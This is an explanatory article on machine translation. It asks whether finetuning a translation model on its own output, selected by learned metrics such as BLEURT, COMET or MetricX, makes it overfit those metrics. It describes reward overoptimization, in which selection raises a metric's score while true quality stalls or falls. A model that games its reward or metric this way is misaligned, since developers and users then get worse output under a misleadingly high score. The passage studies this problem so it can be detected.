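# Does training a translation model on its own metric-selected output make it overfit the metric?

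## What are learned translation metrics, and what would overfitting to one look like?

Neural networks now do nearly all machine translation, and their developers constantly need to know whether a new version translates better than the last. Having professional translators judge this is slow and expensive, so for most decisions developers use an automatic metric, a program that scores each translation. Many of the most successful metrics are also neural networks, trained to predict the ratings that people gave to earlier translations. These are called learned metrics.

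Developers also use learned metrics to improve translation models. They sample many translations of a sentence from a model, keep the one the metric scores highest, and train the same model on what they kept. This is a form of self-training, because the model learns from its own output. The metric only approximates human judgement, so its score may rise by more than the translations improve, or even rise while they get worse. Most of the central experiments on this problem date from 2022 to 2024.

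### From probabilities to a translation

Given a source text x, a translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation y. It does so one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. *Mending the Holes* (2026), a paper on training language models to translate, writes the probability of the whole translation as a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

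Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the source and the tokens so far. Decoding turns these probabilities into a translation.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It is fast, but it cannot undo an early choice that leads to a poor sentence. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial translations, often four. At each step it extends all of them and keeps only the most probable results.

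Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs give different translations. If the draw is unrestricted, it can often land on very unlikely tokens because there are so many of them. *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes, 2023) gives an example from one step of an English–German translation. Only five of the 32,000 tokens had a probability of at least 0.02, but the rest together held 21.4%, so about one draw in five would have picked one of them. The correct token was the second most probable, so greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would have missed it. Epsilon sampling excludes every token below a threshold, ε, usually 0.02, and draws from the rest. Raising the temperature, another setting, gives the less probable of the remaining tokens a better chance.

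### How researchers train a metric on human ratings

BLEU, the older standard metric, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation, so a good paraphrase of the reference can score badly. Learned metrics instead predict how a human would rate the translation.

The ratings come mostly from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition and publishes human assessments of the entries. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025), nearly 50 language pairs have direct assessments, which are scores from 0 to 100 given mostly by non-experts. Only a few pairs have ratings by professionals who mark individual errors, and those ratings go back only to 2020.

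Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) built *BLEURT* from BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors of numbers. They first trained it on about 6.5 million altered Wikipedia sentences, made by replacing words, dropping words, or translating a sentence into another language and back. They then trained it on pairs of a reference and a machine translation to predict human ratings, minimising the mean squared error, which is the average of (human rating − predicted rating)². In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) added the source text as an input. The main version of COMET converts the source, translation and reference into one vector each, multiplies and subtracts these vectors element by element to bring out the differences, and feeds the result to a small network that outputs the score.

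MetricX, Google's family of metrics, is trained in a similar way, but on a larger scale. For MetricX-25, Juraska and colleagues trained a language model with 12 billion parameters on direct assessments, then on an equal mix of direct assessments and professional error ratings. MetricX predicts error points, so lower is better, whereas higher is better for BLEURT and COMET. Here, a "rise" in any metric means a better score.

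BLEURT and the standard COMET are reference-based metrics, which need a human translation to compare with. A quality estimation (QE) metric takes only the source and the translation. CometKiwi is the QE counterpart of COMET, and recent versions of MetricX work with or without a reference because they were trained on both kinds of example. QE metrics are attractive for choosing training data because source text is plentiful and references are scarce. A reference-based metric can also be used if the model's other samples serve as references, as in minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding.

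*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that because CometKiwi uses no reference, it has no input that indicates which language the output should be in.

### Why different metrics make the same mistakes

Raters at WMT mostly assess the output of reasonably competent systems, so the training data contain few examples of very strange text, and a metric's score for such text is an extrapolation. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MetricX-24* by deliberately damaging translations. The previous version, MetricX-23, scored the intact translation above a copy with missing words or sentences in only 58% of cases, and above a copy that contained the whole translation twice in only 38%. The new version, whose training included synthetic examples of bad translations, scored the intact translation higher more than 95% of the time in both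 tests, so developers can repair a weakness once they know about it.

The reference-based COMET-22 has a similar gap. When Zouhar and colleagues gave it Ukrainian output for a task that called for Russian, the output scored 0.797 on average, compared with 0.853 for the correct Russian output and 0.463 for fluent Russian sentences unrelated to the source. Metrics also have milder biases. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, found that current metrics generally track how well a translation conveys the meaning more closely than how natural it sounds. A model tuned on such a metric could plausibly start producing stilted translations with little drop in its score.

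Metrics from different teams share many of these errors because the teams used the same ratings. BLEURT and COMET20, the 2020 version of COMET, were trained on the same human judgements, as were two versions of MetricX (Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues, 2023, *MBR and QE Finetuning*). *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports the same of COMET-22 and CometKiwi. If the raters overlooked a flaw, or no rated system produced it, any network fitted to their ratings is likely to miss it too. Similar architectures add to the overlap. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) shows that selecting translations with one metric also distorts the scores of related metrics.

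### Scoring translations by their errors

The human judgments in the comparison usually use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators highlight every error in a translation and give it a category and a severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) set the weights that most later studies use. A major error, meaning a real mistake in translation or grammar, adds 5 penalty points. A minor imperfection adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it concerns only punctuation. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25, the worst possible score.

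In an invented example, the German source means "The train leaves on Thursday at eight." and the English output is "The train makes its departure on Tuesday at eight". The wrong day is a major error (5), the stilted verb a minor one (1), and the missing full stop a minor punctuation error (0.1), for a total of 6.1. If a second annotator doesn't object to the verb, that annotator's total is 5.1, and the segment's score is the average, 5.6. A system's score is the average over all its segments.

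Differences between systems are small on this scale. In the English–German data of Freitag and colleagues, the machine systems scored between 2.02 and 2.99, and the three human translations scored between 0.75 and 1.41. An improvement of 0.2 points corresponds to one fewer major error per 25 segments.

It also matters who does the rating. For Chinese–English, crowd workers had ranked one of the human translations below all eight machine systems, but professionals using MQM ranked it above all of them. Freitag and colleagues also found that some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did. Ratings from untrained people can therefore be a weaker check than the term "human ratings" suggests.

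*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (November 2026), a study of meme translation, still uses these weights, counting 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one. WMT itself has moved most language pairs to a cheaper protocol, Error Span Annotation, in which annotators mark the errors but then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves.

### A test with three measurements

A higher score on the selection metric, the one that picked the training examples, says little about quality by itself, since raising that score is what the training does. To find out more, researchers can translate the same unseen texts with the model before and after training, using the same decoding method, and compare three things:

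- the score on the selection metric
- the score on a held-out metric, which played no part in the selection
- human ratings, preferably MQM by professionals

Finkelstein and colleagues selected training examples with BLEURT and with a QE version of MetricX, and warned that scores on BLEURT and the related MetricX metric "cannot be trusted as unbiased measures of model quality". Their main held-out metric was COMET20. Because its training data shares human ratings with BLEURT's, they also reported a second metric and hired nine professional translators for an MQM study.

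Overfitting to the metric is a gain on the selection metric without a matching gain in human-judged quality. To separate its mild and severe forms, let ΔS be the gain on the selection metric and ΔH the gain in human-judged quality, measured here as the drop in MQM error score. Let k be the usual human gain per point of metric gain, estimated from systems not tuned on the metric. A metric gain of ΔS should then bring a human gain of about k × ΔS.

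- Score inflation: ΔS is positive and ΔH lies between zero and k × ΔS. The translations may be better, but by less than the score suggests.
- Divergence: ΔS is positive and ΔH is negative. The score rises and the translations get worse.

Suppose one metric point normally goes with 0.2 fewer MQM error points. If a model gains three metric points in training, its MQM score should fall by 0.6, say from 2.0 to 1.4. A fall to only 1.8 would be score inflation, and a rise to 2.3 would be divergence. Divergence is easier to establish in principle because it depends only on whether the MQM score rises or falls, while inflation depends on a good estimate of the 0.2 rate. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work according to which humans would prefer a system that leads by more than one COMET point over 90% of the time, but they expect that figure to be too optimistic when COMET selected the translations.

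Both forms differ from ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training sentences and does worse on new ones. Testing on new sentences reveals ordinary overfitting but not overfitting to the metric, because a model can learn a general habit that the metric rewards and apply it to any text. Detecting that requires judging the translations by something other than the metric. A model can have both problems at once, particularly after training on a small set of sentences.

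The following table gives four possible results, with invented numbers. The model starts with 80 on the selection metric, 70 on the held-out metric and an MQM score of 2.0.

| Outcome after training | Selection metric | Held-out metric | MQM (lower is better) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three improve | 83 | 72 | 1.6 | The translations are better. Inflation is still possible if a gain of 3 points normally brings more than 0.4 MQM points. |
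| Only the selection metric improves | 83 | 70 | 2.0 | Overfitting to the selection metric, which the held-out metric exposes. |
| Both metrics improve, human ratings do not | 83 | 72 | 2.0 | Overfitting to errors that the metrics share. If MQM rose to 2.3, this would be divergence. |
| Everything gets worse | 78 | 67 | 2.6 | The training damaged the model. This is a failure, but it is not overfitting to the metric. |

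The third outcome is troublesome because nobody would notice it without paying for human ratings. Something like it may have occurred when Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, selected English–Icelandic translations with CometKiwi. Every other neural metric also rose, although many outputs contained words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. They collected no human ratings for that pair, so the metric gains can't be checked against human judgment.

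WMT's 2025 competition offers a similar hint. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, while human raters placed it considerably below the best. This is weaker evidence than a before-and-after comparison because competing systems differ in many ways.

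Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes report all three measurements for selection at inference (when the finished model translates), without any extra training. They used epsilon sampling to draw 1,024 translations of each sentence, first at a temperature of 1 and then at 2, and each time picked one by MBR decoding with BLEURT.

| Language pair and decoding | BLEURT (selection) | COMET20 (held-out) | MQM (lower is better) |
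|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, beam search | 74.4 | 58.0 | 1.36 |
| English–German, MBR, temperature 1 | 78.6 | 61.9 | 1.04 |
| English–German, MBR, temperature 2 | 79.6 | 60.0 | 1.26 |
| English–Chinese, beam search | 61.9 | 36.0 | 4.77 |
| English–Chinese, MBR, temperature 1 | 67.2 | 44.1 | 3.61 |
| English–Chinese, MBR, temperature 2 | 68.9 | 45.1 | 4.40 |

Going from temperature 1 to 2 raised BLEURT for both language pairs, but the professionals found the translations significantly worse, so the metric and human judgment diverged. COMET20 fell by 1.9 points for German, which hinted at the problem, but for Chinese it rose along with BLEURT. Detecting the divergence also depends on the starting point. The translations at temperature 2 were better than beam search on all three measures, so a study that compared only those two settings would have reported an improvement.

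## How is a translation model trained on its own metric-selected output?

Sampling a thousand translations of every sentence and scoring them all is too slow for a translation service that has to answer at once. Finkelstein and colleagues proposed doing this work once, in advance, and training the model to imitate the results. They call the method QE finetuning or MBR finetuning, depending on the rule that picks the translations. Their larger self-training experiments ran like this:

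1. Collect source sentences. These need no translations, so the team took 200,000 English sentences at random from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.
2. Sample candidates. The model translates each sentence 256 times by epsilon sampling, with ε = 0.02.
3. Score the candidates with a learned metric.
4. Keep the winner, y*, and discard the other 255.
5. Finetune the same model on the pairs (x, y*).
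6. Translate new text with a cheap method, such as beam search or greedy decoding.

Step 5 uses the ordinary training loss for translation, the negative log-probability of the target:

L = −Σₜ log P(y*ₜ | x, y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁)

The metric affects the model only through the choice of y*, which this loss uses just as it would use a human translation. It makes no difference whether y* scored much higher than the other candidates or only slightly higher, or whether all 256 were poor.

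Selection can turn a rare output into a common target. Suppose the model produces a certain translation once in 100 samples on average, and the metric scores it above everything else the model is likely to produce. The chance that it appears at least once among 256 samples, and so becomes the target, is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. With eight samples, the chance is about 8%.

Finkelstein and colleagues also used the metric to choose among versions of each model saved during training, keeping the one with the best BLEURT score on a development set. For MBR finetuning, they had already used BLEURT to select the training examples.

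### Two rules for picking the winner

Let C be the set of N candidates for a source x. QE reranking gives each candidate one score, q(x, y), from a QE metric:

y* = the y in C with the highest q(x, y)

MBR decoding averages a reference-based metric, u(y, y′), over the whole set, with each y′ in turn as the reference:

y* = the y in C with the highest (1/N) Σ u(y, y′), summed over all y′ in C

The average estimates how well y would score against a reference drawn at random from the model's own translations. The sum includes y's comparison with itself, but the example below omits it because it adds nearly the same amount to every candidate.

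Take again the German sentence that means "The train leaves on Thursday at eight." The model produces four candidates:

- A: "The train leaves on Thursday at eight."
- B: "The train departs on Thursday at eight."
- C: "The train leaves Thursday at 8."
- D: "The train sets off at eight o'clock on Thursday morning."

The scores are invented.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | MBR average | QE score |
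|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.70 | **0.85** | 0.86 |
| B | 0.94 | – | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.91 | 0.82 | – | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 | – | 0.70 | **0.90** |

QE reranking picks D, and MBR decoding picks A. D contains an error because the source does not mention the morning, but the sentence is fluent and the QE metric did not detect the error. MBR decoding avoids D because no other candidate mentions a morning. However, MBR decoding can favor an error that several candidates share. If three of the four candidates had said "Tuesday", each would have scored well against the other two, and MBR decoding would probably have picked one of them. A QE metric takes the source as input, so it might penalize the wrong day.

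MBR decoding therefore depends on how well the model's samples substitute for references. In experiments by Finkelstein and colleagues, QE finetuning did at least as well as MBR finetuning when a model learned from its own output, but worse when a stronger model supplied the candidates. They suspect that this dependence on sample quality explains the difference.

### What the scoring costs

QE reranking runs the metric once per candidate, so the number of runs grows linearly with the number of candidates, N. MBR decoding runs it once per ordered pair of candidates, or N(N − 1) times, which grows quadratically. With 4 candidates, QE reranking takes 4 runs and MBR decoding takes 12. With 256 candidates, they take 256 and 65,280.

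At Google in 2023, scoring 256 candidates for one sentence with the QE metric took about 4.2 seconds on a TPUv3, one of the company's chips for neural networks. MBR decoding took about 7.65 minutes, or 109 times as long, even on the newer and faster TPUv4. For the 200,000 Common Crawl sentences, scoring took 7.3 hours on 32 TPUv3 chips with QE and 5.1 hours on 5,000 TPUv4 chips with MBR. The ratio of 109 is specific to this set-up, because the two methods used different metrics as well as different chips.

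Long texts limit the choice of selection method. In *Introducing the NewsPaLM MBR and QE Dataset*, Finkelstein, Vilar and Freitag (2024) sampled 512 candidates for single sentences and for passages of up to 512 tokens. They used MBR decoding with BLEURT for the sentences. For the passages, they used QE reranking because BLEURT accepts at most 512 tokens for the candidate and reference together, and MBR decoding with MetricX required too much computation.

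Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the computation needed for MBR decoding. *When is more search useful?* (Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins, 2026) describes methods that drop unpromising candidates early or compare each candidate with a few clusters of pseudo-references instead of every pseudo-reference. These methods don't reduce the computation needed to generate the candidates, which can be a major part of the total with large language models.

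The remaining way to reduce computation is to sample fewer candidates. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues drew 1,024 candidates per sentence. With one small translation model, about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their total gain by 128 candidates, while others kept improving. They measured the gain with COMET-22, which was also the selection metric in their MBR experiments, so some of the late gains may be higher scores without better translations. Small pools may be enough for training data. Finkelstein and colleagues tried 32, 64, 128 and 256 candidates for QE finetuning and found that 256 gave no better a model than 32.

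### Repeated rounds

In the procedure above, all the candidates come from the original model. *RAFT* (Reward rAnked FineTuning; Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) instead repeats the cycle, sampling from the updated model each time. "Reward" is the usual term for the selection score in this line of research. In each round, RAFT draws a batch of inputs, samples K outputs for each from the current model, keeps the one with the highest reward and finetunes the model on those outputs. The rounds continue until the reward stops rising. Dong and colleagues developed RAFT for language and image models in general.

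He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, applied it to translation with QE metrics as the reward. They used batches of 1,024 source sentences with only 8 candidates per sentence, and trained one model for 10 rounds and another for 20. The finished models translated with beam search.

Repetition removes a limit. In a single round, every target is something the original model was reasonably likely to say. In later rounds the candidates come from a model that has already moved towards the metric's preferences, so outputs that were once too rare to be sampled can come within reach. Dong and colleagues write down where this would end for a model flexible enough to get there:

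P(y | x) = 1 for the y with the highest reward among all possible outputs, and 0 for every other y

With a perfect metric this would be the ideal translator. With a learned metric, the highest-scoring of all possible texts may well owe its place to a scoring error. To hold the model back, Dong and colleagues offer an optional penalty, ranking the outputs by

r(x, y) − β log [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)]

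Here r is the reward, P₀ is the initial model's probability and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers an output's score if the current model assigns it a much higher probability than the initial model did.

### Keeping more than the winner

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, keep every sample whose score exceeds a threshold, τ. ReST alternates between two kinds of step. In a Grow step, the current model translates the source sentences of its original training set many times over, and the new translations join the human ones. In an Improve step, the model trains on the part of this collection that scores above τ:

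J = average of F(x, y; τ) × L(x, y), where F is 1 if the score exceeds τ and 0 otherwise

Each Grow step is followed by several Improve steps that reuse its samples, since generating them takes a lot of compute. The threshold τ rises with each Improve step, through values such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Each increase leaves less training data, and large models quickly overfit small datasets, so each step also uses a lower learning rate to make smaller changes to the model. Human translations that pass the threshold stay in the training data to keep the model from drifting too far.

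Gulcehre and colleagues describe RAFT as a special case of ReST, with one Improve step per Grow step and a threshold set at a fixed quantile of the current scores. The versions used for translation, however, select training examples differently. RAFT, as He, Wang and colleagues applied it, compares candidates only with others for the same source. Every sentence contributes one example, even if its best candidate is bad, and adding ten points to all the scores would not change the selection. ReST applies the same threshold to all sentences, so an easy sentence may contribute dozens of translations and a hard one none. This tilts the training set towards sentences whose translations score highly on the metric.

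*Don't Throw Away Data* (2024) trains the model on several of the candidates that MBR scoring ranks highest, to show it more of the range of good translations than the top candidate alone can.

### Learning from a stronger model

The model that generates the candidates (the teacher) can be different from the model trained on them (the student). Finkelstein and colleagues also trained their small translation model (375 million parameters) on selected output from PaLM-2 Bison, a large language model from Google. The selection rules stay the same, but the student can learn words and constructions that it would never have sampled. Any improvement then combines the effect of learning from another model with the effect of selecting by the metric.

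Current systems use this variant. For the *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, Google's Translate Research Team (2026) sampled 128 translations per source from Gemini 2.5 Flash and used MetricX-24-QE to select the best for finetuning the smaller Gemma 3 models. The team also used MetricX to choose the sources. From a million source texts per language pair, they picked those where one random sample beat the greedy translation by the most on MetricX, expecting these to benefit most from the full search. This favours sources whose candidate translations get very different MetricX scores, whether or not a human would see much difference between them. The team then applied reinforcement learning, with MetricX again among the rewards.

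Self-training remains possible at this scale as well: Finkelstein, Vilar and Freitag also finetuned PaLM-2 Bison on translations selected from its own output.

### Weighting every sample

An older method uses the scores of all the samples. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, minimise the expected loss, or risk, of the model's translations:

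R = Σ P(y | x) × Δ(y, reference), summed over the possible translations y of x and over all training sentences

Δ is a loss such as the negative BLEU score, so lower is better. In an example from Shen and colleagues' paper, three translations have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83. There are too many possible translations to sum over, so the researchers approximate the sum with about 100 samples and rescale the samples' probabilities to add up to 1.

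Minimum risk training changes the model, unlike the similarly named minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which only chooses a translation. It also differs from QE and MBR finetuning, which discard bad samples. Minimum risk training lowers the probability of bad samples, by more the worse they score, and draws new samples as the model changes. The metric therefore affects every update, and the size of the score differences matters.

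Shen and colleagues needed a human reference for every training sentence and used BLEU as the metric. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) later used the same training method with learned metrics, including BLEURT.

### Separating selection from self-training

If a model improves after QE finetuning, the improvement may come from extra training on new source sentences with its own output as the target, rather than from using the metric to select that output.

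In theory, training on unselected output should do nothing. If the samples follow the model's own probabilities exactly, the average push on its parameters is

Σ P(y | x) ∇ log P(y | x) = Σ ∇P(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The updates from different translations cancel because each translation already appears as often as the model predicts.

Training a translation model on its own output can raise its BLEU score even when no metric selects that output. In *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation*, He, Gu and colleagues (2019) trained an English–German model on 100,000 sentence pairs and had it translate millions more English sentences by beam search. They then trained it on these translations, and finally on the original pairs again. BLEU rose from 15.6 to 17.5. The score was 17.0 when they used plain sampling instead of beam search, and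 16.3 when they kept beam search but removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dropout seems to help by forcing the model to give the same translation under many small disturbances.

A study of selection therefore needs a control in which the same model is finetuned on unselected output for the same source sentences. Finkelstein and colleagues used beam search output. In English–German, finetuning on it lowered the held-out COMET20 score by 0.7 points, while QE finetuning on the same source sentences raised it by 1.8, so self-training alone cannot explain that gain. Their English–Japanese control is less informative because the model had its best BLEURT score before any finetuning. They therefore reported the base model's score again, which does not show how much damage the training did.

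Beam output is still an imperfect comparison for the selected translations, because those were sampled. Training on a random candidate from the same pool would better isolate the effect of selection. Gulcehre and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a German–English dataset. Their base model had an average reward of 70.9. Training on the whole collection, without filtering, brought it to 71.9, and four filtered Improve steps brought it to 77.8. Most of the increase came after filtering began, though the filtered model also had more training steps.

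When a stronger teacher supplies the translations, the control should be a model trained on the teacher's unselected output. Finkelstein, Vilar and Freitag made a version of their whole dataset with greedy decoding for this purpose. The TranslateGemma team compared its finished models with the original Gemma 3, so the effect of selection can't be separated from the effects of the teacher, some added human translations and the reinforcement learning.

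## Why can selection raise the score more than the quality?

Even an unbiased metric, whose errors are random, gives inflated scores to the candidates a developer selects with it. It overrates some of the 256 candidates and underrates others, and an overrated candidate is more likely to get the highest score.

### When the errors are pure chance

Let Q be the true quality of a candidate and E the metric's error on it, so that the score is S = Q + E. Suppose that, among the candidates for one source, Q and E are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The candidates with a given score s then have an average quality of

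s × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E))

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this identity. Because Q and S are jointly normal, the average of Q given S = s is a linear function of s. Its slope is the covariance of Q and S, which equals var(Q), divided by var(S). This holds at every score, including the winner's, so selection raises the average quality by that fraction of what it adds to the score, and the rest of the score's increase is luck.

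The expected maximum of n normal draws is about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean for n = 8, 2.07 for n = 32 and 2.83 for n = 256. If quality Q and metric error E are independent and each has a variance of 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 256 candidates scores 2.83 × 1.41 = 4.0 points above the mean on average. Half of that gain, 2.0 points, is better translation, and the other half is metric error. With a perfect metric, the selected candidate would be 2.83 points better than average.

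The same metric could be adequate for comparing two ordinary systems. Its errors average out to roughly zero over a thousand sentences, so a difference in score reflects an equal difference in quality. Selection stops the errors from averaging out because it favors the candidates that the metric scores too high.

This is score inflation. It can't turn into divergence, because the fraction lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on n. A larger pool therefore always gives better translations, though the gains shrink as the pool grows.

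In principle, a learned metric could avoid even the inflation. Minimising the mean squared error pushes its score for a translation towards the average rating of all the translations it can't distinguish from that one. If the scores reached those averages, they would already be discounted for luck. But the discount would be right only for texts like the rated ones, and samples are often worse than those, as Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) point out in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*.

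### What it takes for the quality to fall

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses what happens as selection gets ever stricter, still assuming that errors are independent of quality. The result depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. If it falls fast enough, as it does for normal errors, quality keeps rising without limit. If it falls more slowly than any exponential function (a heavy tail), an extreme score is nearly always due to an enormous error. The selected output is then no better than an average sample, so the gain from less strict selection is lost.

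If the metric's errors are independent of quality, selection can't lower the quality below that of the original model. It can do so only if the large errors fall on bad translations. Suppose that one sample in 1,000 is a broken translation with a quality of −3, which the metric overrates by 10 points. Its score of 7 is higher than almost any other, so it is selected whenever it is in the pool.

| Candidates | Score gain, chance errors only | Quality gain, chance errors only | Probability of a broken candidate | Score gain with broken candidates | Quality gain with broken candidates |
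|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 3.2% | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 256 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 23% | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 1,024 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 64% | 6.1 | −1.1 |

The fault does little harm with 32 candidates, but with 1,024 it makes the output worse than no selection at all, even though the score is at its highest. Someone who read a few dozen samples from this model would probably not see the fault. A higher sampling temperature should have a similar effect to a larger pool because it makes odd translations more common. This may be what happened when Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes raised the temperature to 2.

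Errors can also do harm without being large or biased. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The metric is exactly right about translations more than one point from the average, and has a normal error with a variance of 4 on the rest. Its average error is zero at every level of quality. But translations that score above 4 have an average quality of only about 0.3, less than half that of translations that score above 1, and no cutoff, however high, brings the average above 1. This is because a score above 6, for example, requires either a translation that good, which has a one-in-a-billion chance, or a middling translation with a large positive error, which is about a million times more likely.

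Translation metrics have bounded scores (COMET-22 runs from 0 to 1 and MetricX from 0 to 25), so their errors can't have heavy tails in the strict sense. Errors that depend on quality are therefore the likelier cause of any divergence between score and quality. A bound doesn't protect against these errors, because selection picks a broken translation whenever it outscores the other candidates.

### How far selection moves the model

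Researchers often measure the strength of selection by how far it shifts the output away from the original model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For every output, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and average this over the new outputs. For the best of n samples, the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose all possible outputs are ranked by score, and let u be the share of the model's probability that lies below a given output. For a single random sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies an output's probability by that factor. The average logarithm of the factor is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). For the best of n, the average of log u is −1/n, which gives log n − (n − 1)/n.

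The distance is about 1.2 for n = 8, 2.5 for n = 32 and 4.5 for n = 256. At 4.5, selection makes a typical selected translation about 90 times more probable than it was under the original model. Each doubling of n adds only about 0.7, so sampling alone moves the output away from the original model slowly.

The derivation assumes that no two candidates tie and that no single output has a noticeable probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that without the second assumption the formula is only an upper bound on the distance. It overstates the distance by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output, so it is nearly exact when the same sample is unlikely to turn up twice. In the paper's toy example, where the model has only two equally probable outputs, the true distance never exceeds log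 2, or 0.69, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

Short sentences with few sensible translations are closer to the toy case than long ones. If the top-scoring translation of a sentence has a probability of 1 in 100, the true distance levels off at log 100, about 4.6, however many samples are drawn. The formula also assumes that each output has a fixed score, but in MBR decoding the score depends on the rest of the pool. A cruder limit covers MBR decoding too. Picking one of n samples by any rule can make an output at most n times as probable, so the distance is at most log n, or about 5.5 for 256 candidates. Both limits apply to a single round of training.

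### True reward against distance

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes with this distance, using reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers to a prompt people will prefer. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters provided the labels instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used a small model to pick the best of n answers and scored that answer with the large model.

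The small model's score kept rising with n. The true reward rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL distance, it followed

R = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are constants fitted for each small reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000, a distance of 10. The peak is at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their true reward declined more slowly.

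One of their prompts is a riddle about something full of holes that still holds water. Of 10 answers, the small model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and that answer had a true reward of 0.48. Of 100 answers, it scored a sentence about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but that answer had a true reward of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, though, and the highest-scoring of 30,000 answers to this one had a higher true reward than "A sponge".

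The α term is what we would expect if the score's errors were purely random. The expected maximum of n normal draws is about 1.3d for n = 8, 32 and 256, so with normal errors both score and quality grow almost in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to text unlike the reward model's training data, where the model's scores no longer track quality.

Later work has qualified most of these findings. The distances on the horizontal axis came from the formula that Beirami and colleagues later showed to be an upper bound. As for the decline, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails. They concluded that answers with large errors must tend to be bad, though nobody has yet explained why. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the original finding to methods that train on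 preferences without a separate reward model, with quality judged by GPT-4.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove, for normally distributed quality, that the true gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K the KL distance, M the number of human comparisons and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the data size, increasing it further can bring no more real improvement. In their experiments, a judge with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and they selected from up to 8,192 answers. The highest true reward they reached grew with √log M. This fitted far better than growth with M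 or √M, but hardly better than log M for the smallest reward model. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

Reward models and translation metrics are closely related. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that CometKiwi, with only 550 million parameters, was about as good as current reward models at telling which of two German translations people had rated higher, and better than them for Chinese. A similar rise and fall in quality is therefore plausible for translation metrics, but the constants don't transfer. Self-training with 256 candidates goes to a distance of 4.5 at most in one round, and with a good metric, quality may peak beyond that. Only human ratings of translations can settle this, and none of these curves is based on human judgement of the selected answers. Each uses a model or a theorem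 instead.

### Errors that a model can learn

A model trained on the selected translations will reproduce some of their features more than others, and which ones depends on the kind of error the metric made.

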